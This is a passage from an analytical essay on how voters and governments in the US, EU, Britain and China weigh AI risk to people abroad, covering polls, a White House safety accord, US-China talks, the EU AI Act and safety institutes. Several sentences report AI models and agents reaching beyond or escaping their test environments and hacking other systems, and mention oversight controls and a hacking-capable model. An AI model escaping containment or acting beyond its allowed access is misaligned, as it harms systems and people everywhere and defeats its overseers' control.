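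In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed down, but 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Respondents could rate both aims as important without saying which they would give up.

When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed in AI development, the result depends on how clearly the question says that caution could mean falling behind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who chose careful development could still hope that the United States would stay ahead. A Politico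 poll in September 2026 made the risk of falling behind explicit. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind.

So most American voters prefer safety to speed, but they may not put safety ahead of beating China. This fits the models of a race better than it fits the idea that voters don't care about the danger. It also suggests that evidence of a secure American lead would make it easier for a president to slow AI development, and that news of Chinese progress would make it harder.

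### Whose safety voters have in mind

A voter can want slower AI development without thinking about foreigners. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including their own. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another September survey, by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These answers support the argument from self-interest at least as much as they show concern for people abroad.

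How much foreigners benefit from a democracy's AI safety policy also depends on which danger its voters fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A government can partly shield its own population from misuse but not from a loss of control over AI, so voters who mainly fear misuse might be satisfied with policies that protect only their own country.

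No poll described here measures how much voters would pay to protect people in other countries from AI. A useful experiment would offer respondents two programmes at the same cost, one that protects only their own country and one that protects their country slightly less but also protects everyone else. The share who chose the second would measure the altruism that the earlier example of domestic defences and built-in safeguards depends on.

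### From opinion to votes

A president needs the support of a winning coalition, whose views may differ from those of the whole population. In the CBS poll, 55% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, but only 41% of Republicans did. A Republican president who refuses to slow AI down is therefore closer to his supporters than to the country. He would risk more with independents, 58% of whom wanted a stop or slowdown.

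Voters who dislike a leader's AI policy also need a better alternative to vote for. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. But 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Most voters therefore saw no challenger worth switching to on AI.

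Other democracies have less recent evidence. In January 2025, a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI found that 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to ban AI that is smarter than humans. Britain isn't leading the AI race, so its voters would give up less by slowing down than Americans would.

People in other countries do not have much confidence in the governments leading AI development. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The United States was more trusted than autocratic China, but most people in a typical country did not trust it to regulate a technology that could harm them.

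### Support for an international agreement

An agreement that slowed every country down would remove the drawback that divides American voters, which is falling behind other countries. Support for it might be closer to the 77% in the Quinnipiac poll than to the even split in the Politico one. That depends on voters believing that China would comply, and people who doubt it may see a joint slowdown as a unilateral one.

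Polls on national laws are only a rough guide to how much voters value people abroad. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a survey on a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9% opposed. Neither result shows how many people would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, which an agreement with China might require.

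Team Human is a campaign that aims to turn this general support into pressure for a treaty. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) announced its launch in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in October. Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total lead the campaign, and its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialised chips used to build advanced AI, that the United States, China and other major countries agree to slow down together, and that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do.

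The number of subscribers is weak evidence of support, because people can follow a science channel without wanting a treaty. Some of the creators' reasons are also mainly about other problems, such as misinformation and the environment. But the campaign addresses a weakness in the polls, which count people who would never write to a politician about AI. Signers give a postal code so that the campaign can send their signatures to their representatives, who then learn how many constituents care enough to act.

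People in most countries can sign, including China, Nigeria and Bangladesh. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, but a signer in Nigeria cannot vote against those lawmakers. Signatures from Nigeria can influence policy only if the lawmakers or their voters care what happens there.

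## What governments have done about AI risk beyond their borders

Since 2023, governments have had several chances to show how much weight they give to people abroad. The four positions lead to different expectations about what governments would do.

| Position | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders discount harm abroad | Protection that stops at the border or covers only allies | Costly measures that mainly protect foreigners |
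| Large coalitions still contribute more | Democracies doing more than autocracies | An autocracy doing as much at a similar cost |
| Self-interest is enough | Heavy spending on dangers that also threaten voters | Little spending on those dangers |
| Rivalry matters more | Leading countries refusing to slow down, whatever their form of government | A country slowing down while a rival catches up |

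Most of what governments have done so far has required little sacrifice, so it is hard to tell how much any of them would give up for foreigners.

### American policy before the accord

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. As with climate policy, the change of party is the simplest explanation. The size of the winning coalition had not changed, so it can't explain the decision. A sudden Chinese advance can't explain it either. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, on the day Trump revoked the order, but the Republicans had promised to revoke it in their platform six months earlier.

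Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race for global dominance and recommends more than 90 actions, most of them meant to speed up development or the construction of data centres. A few are meant to improve safety, including research into how AI models work and how to control them, and tests of whether models could help someone build weapons. The plan would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Published research helps developers everywhere, and DNA screening makes an engineered pandemic less likely in every country. These measures fit the argument from self-interest, since they cost little and protect Americans too.

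The plan's foreign policy fits the rivalry view better. The United States would offer allies packages of American chips, models and software, ask them to adopt similar export controls, and have its diplomats counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The packages would be a club good, since countries outside the group would get no comparable offer. The plan does not propose pacing AI development.

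### The White House accord

Executives from six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) joined Trump on 29 September 2026 in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It sets out four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and unintended hacking by the model itself.
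2. A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

People abroad could benefit a good deal from this, because the companies offer much the same models in many countries. Better containment during testing would also protect people in other countries, because a model connected to the internet can do damage anywhere. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

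The accord that top tech firms signed to "self-police" AI development creates no new legal requirements, so neither the American government nor anyone abroad can enforce it. The auditors report to the company's own board. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Under the text, the four steps could still be made law later.

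According to Rugaber and colleagues, the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Both the large-coalition argument and the argument from self-interest predict that an elected leader will respond to worried voters with a measure that is easy to adopt and happens to protect foreigners as well. Neither argument explains why the measure is so weak when a majority of voters want AI development to slow down.

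Rivalry with China could explain that. Three days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said that people who wanted to slow AI down wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. But he also compared fears about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax, so he might refuse to slow down even without a rival.

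His reasoning also doesn't fit the models of a race well. In Gan's model, the leading country can pause for a while before its rival overtakes it, so a large lead should make slowing down easier. Trump treated the lead as a reason to carry on. This makes sense if he wants the largest possible lead or thinks a pause would achieve nothing, but not if only the fear of falling behind stops him from slowing down.

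### The dialogue with China

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and discussed its risks again at their leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two countries planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead.

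In September, Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two countries' trade negotiations included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

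Within a day of the announcement, Trump said he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI, arguing that a country in the lead should not open up its technology. He was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

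In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious plans for that month. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

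Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, according to Bessent's account the next day, was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

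The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both countries apply the new version to other major military operations, people everywhere will be somewhat safer from an accidental war. That benefit depends on both countries restraining themselves, and the understanding so far has no monitoring.

Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two governments could reach it. Both would lose from a war started by a machine, and neither falls behind in the race by keeping a human in charge of an attack. The incident channel is similar. By contrast, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.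 The two governments have agreed on measures that don't change the balance between them, and have refused or avoided any that might. This pattern is the best evidence for the rivalry view in the record so far.

Other countries benefit only indirectly from the US-China channel. If an American company lost control of an AI system, the US government might use the channel to warn China, but it has not promised to warn countries such as Indonesia or Kenya. Those countries would still benefit if the warning helped stop the incident from spreading or kept the United States and China from blaming each other for it.

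### What European rules do for everyone else

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making AI safety a legal requirement. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale in the EU, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

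These rules are meant to protect people in the EU, but they also protect people elsewhere when a company releases the same version of a model worldwide. Training a model not to help with biological weapons costs about the same whether the company sells the model in one country or a hundred. Under a code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies are expected to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and any reduction in that risk benefits everyone.

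The spillover is weaker when a company can treat Europe separately. It could protect only Europeans by adding a filter for European users, or by delaying the European release while selling the model elsewhere.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation that led to better containment in Californian laboratories would protect computers in every country. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption applies to these incidents. If they are right, the Act offers even Europeans little protection against a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use.

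The Act also lets companies export systems that it bans at home. Its prohibitions cover selling, supplying or using certain systems in the EU, such as those that score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to worse treatment. A European company can still sell such a system to a government outside the EU, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. Separate export rules require a licence for some surveillance technology, but they do not ban a product just because the AI Act does. When the European Parliament passed the Act in 2024, Amnesty International criticised allowing these exports as a double standard. The EU similarly lets companies make pesticides for export after banning their use at home.

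This is the clearest case in AI policy of a democracy discounting harm abroad. European lawmakers decided these systems were too harmful for their own citizens but left companies free to sell them abroad. However, the harm from social scoring stays where a government uses it. An AI system that humans could not control would threaten Europeans wherever a company sold it, so lawmakers would have a selfish reason to restrict its export.

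The EU's stricter rules for powerful models also support the rivalry view to some extent. The United States and the EU's members are all democracies, so the size of their winning coalitions can't easily explain why the United States relies on a voluntary accord and the EU on fines. A more obvious difference is that most of the leading companies are American. If European rules slow those companies down, much of the loss falls on American shareholders and workers, who can't vote in European elections. The EU is therefore protecting its citizens partly at foreigners' expense, so its rules don't show how it would behave if the leading companies were European.

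### Summits and votes

International statements on AI give a longer list of countries to compare, though signing one costs almost nothing.

| Decision | United States | China | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | About 60 countries signed, but Britain also refused |
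| UN resolution creating a scientific panel on AI, August 2025 | Did not block it | Did not block it | Passed without a vote |
| Appointment of the panel's 40 members, February 2026 | Against | For | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed it |

China supported all five and the United States three, but signatures are poor evidence that the autocracy cares more about foreigners than the democracy does. The Paris statement called for AI to be open, inclusive and safe but did not oblige anyone to do anything, and the New Delhi declaration was also voluntary. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement does not show a lack of interest in safety, since Britain said it declined partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security.

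The UN vote on the AI panel is more revealing, because the panel's reports will be a global public good. Its 40 scientists assess the evidence on AI and publish their findings, which helps countries that can't afford their own research. Most democracies that voted were in favour, as were China and Russia. The United States voted against, arguing that the UN had no business dictating how to govern AI. That fits the rivalry view, since the leading country has the most to lose from shared control, although the panel can only advise. Paraguay also voted against, though it has no lead in AI to defend. The United States can still read the panel's reports, so it will benefit from them despite its vote.

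### What safety institutes spend and publish

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, and the United States followed soon after. Governments' budgets are a better sign of their commitment than the agreements they sign. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has about £66 million a year, or nearly £1 per person. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had about $10 million a year, or 3 cents per person.

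The basic contribution model predicts the opposite, with the larger democracy paying for everything and the smaller one paying nothing. One reason for the difference may be that testing in one country doesn't fully replace testing in another. Britain may also want influence over a technology that mostly comes from abroad. The comparison also leaves out American spending through other agencies and the safety work of American companies, which probably costs much more than either institute's budget.

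Even so, the American figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-interest is enough. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $1 billion a year on AI safety would be worthwhile for the benefits to Americans alone, but the American institute gets about 1% of that. In this case, foreigners are underprotected mainly because the American government spends too little on protecting its own citizens.

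Much of what the institutes produce reaches people abroad. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so a university in Kenya can run the same kinds of test as the British government. It also leads the Alignment Project, which in February 2026 announced grants to 60 research projects in eight countries, from a £27 million fund that includes money from companies and other governments. But the institute keeps some results private. If it finds a way around a model's safeguards, for example, publishing the details before the company has fixed the problem would help attackers everywhere.

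The American institute also publishes tests, including one that found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. But in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute and gave it the added task of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments. A publicly funded body meant to make AI safer can therefore also work against rules that people in other countries want for their own protection.

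### Early access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. The 11 partners Anthropic named at the start were all based in the United States and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations got access.

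Britain had an early advantage over other governments outside the United States. Its AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results within days. In one test, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. The European Commission reportedly still had no access to it in May, although the EU has more than six times Britain's population.

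Access was therefore limited to members, but many of the resulting repairs also benefited outsiders. When Apple or Microsoft fixes its software, customers in almost every country get the update, and Linux runs on servers all over the world. A hospital in Peru that uses standard software benefits almost as much as one in Texas. The repairs did not help people who depend on software that no member maintained, such as a government's own tax or benefits system.

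The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The value of early access is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

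This was mainly a company's decision, so it is weak evidence of how elected leaders would act. But it shows how easily an AI developer can protect some countries before others, and how much outsiders can still gain. If repairs by members fix 80% of the weaknesses that matter to a country without access, that country still faces a fifth of the original danger, and its government can't do much about it until the model or its findings become available. A democratic leader who controlled access might well put her own country and its allies first, as governments did with Covid-19 vaccines. She would have less reason to keep the repairs from others, since an infected computer abroad can be used to attack her voters.

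### China as the yardstick

We need to know what autocracies do abroad before we can say that democracies lose their advantage there. China is the only autocracy with AI companies close to the frontier, so most of the comparison is with China.

China has made more proposals for international cooperation on AI than the United States. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025. It also led a 2024 UN resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. The United States had led one on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier, and both passed without a vote. Poorer countries would gain from training and access to technology, but China's proposals do not limit what Chinese companies may build. China also has an interest in shared rules that might restrain the United States, which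 is ahead of it in AI.

Xi has spoken more cautiously about AI than Trump. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Xi gives up nothing by saying this as long as China isn't slowing down. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment report that Chinese officials resist a slowdown and that technology and policy experts are sceptical, much like the reaction in the United States.

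China's domestic rules are stricter than American federal rules in some respects. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots and assess their security before launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content, which protects the party leadership more than it protects ordinary users. Selectorate theory predicts this of a small-coalition government. But China also requires labels on AI-generated material, which help the public recognise fakes, and official guidance published in 2025 discusses the danger of losing control over AI.

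Like the EU's rules, China's chatbot rules protect people at home. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that offers a chatbot only abroad doesn't have to meet them. As with river pollution, both systems protect people at home more than people abroad, and the rules don't clearly show that the gap is larger in the democratic system.

### How little a handful of countries can prove

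Even a perfect record of what these governments did could not settle the argument, because so few of them can build the most advanced AI. If we ranked the United States, the EU and China by how much they had done for people abroad, and the form of government made no difference, China would still have a one-in-three chance of coming last. With only one autocracy in the ranking, we would need at least 20 governments to bring that chance down to the 5% threshold that researchers usually use.

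Adding countries without advanced AI would increase the number of cases but change the question, because we can't tell from Paraguay's vote at the UN whether Paraguay would slow down if it were ahead in AI.

The United States, the EU and China also differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish why the United States refuses to slow down. It is a democracy, leads in AI, is home to most of the top AI companies and has a president who doubts the danger, and any of these could explain the refusal. The EU is also a democracy but shares none of the other traits, and China shares none of the four. Comparing the United States with the EU suggests that being a democracy isn't enough to explain the refusal, but it can't show which of the other three traits matters most.

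Comparing policies within one country avoids some of these problems. Biden's reporting rule and Trump's repeal of it came from the same political system, and the United States was ahead in AI throughout, so a leader's party and beliefs must matter. But the size of the winning coalition also stayed the same, so the repeal doesn't show what would have happened with a smaller one.

Testing whether democracies' edge over autocracies shrinks abroad is harder still. We would need to know, in the same units, how much a democracy and an autocracy each spend on AI safety at home and on safety work that also benefits other countries. We have rough budgets for the American and British institutes but no comparable Chinese figure, and none of the budgets separates the two kinds of work. Safety institutes could make a useful start by reporting how much they spend on research, tools and test results that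 anyone can use, and how much on work they share only with their own government and its allies.
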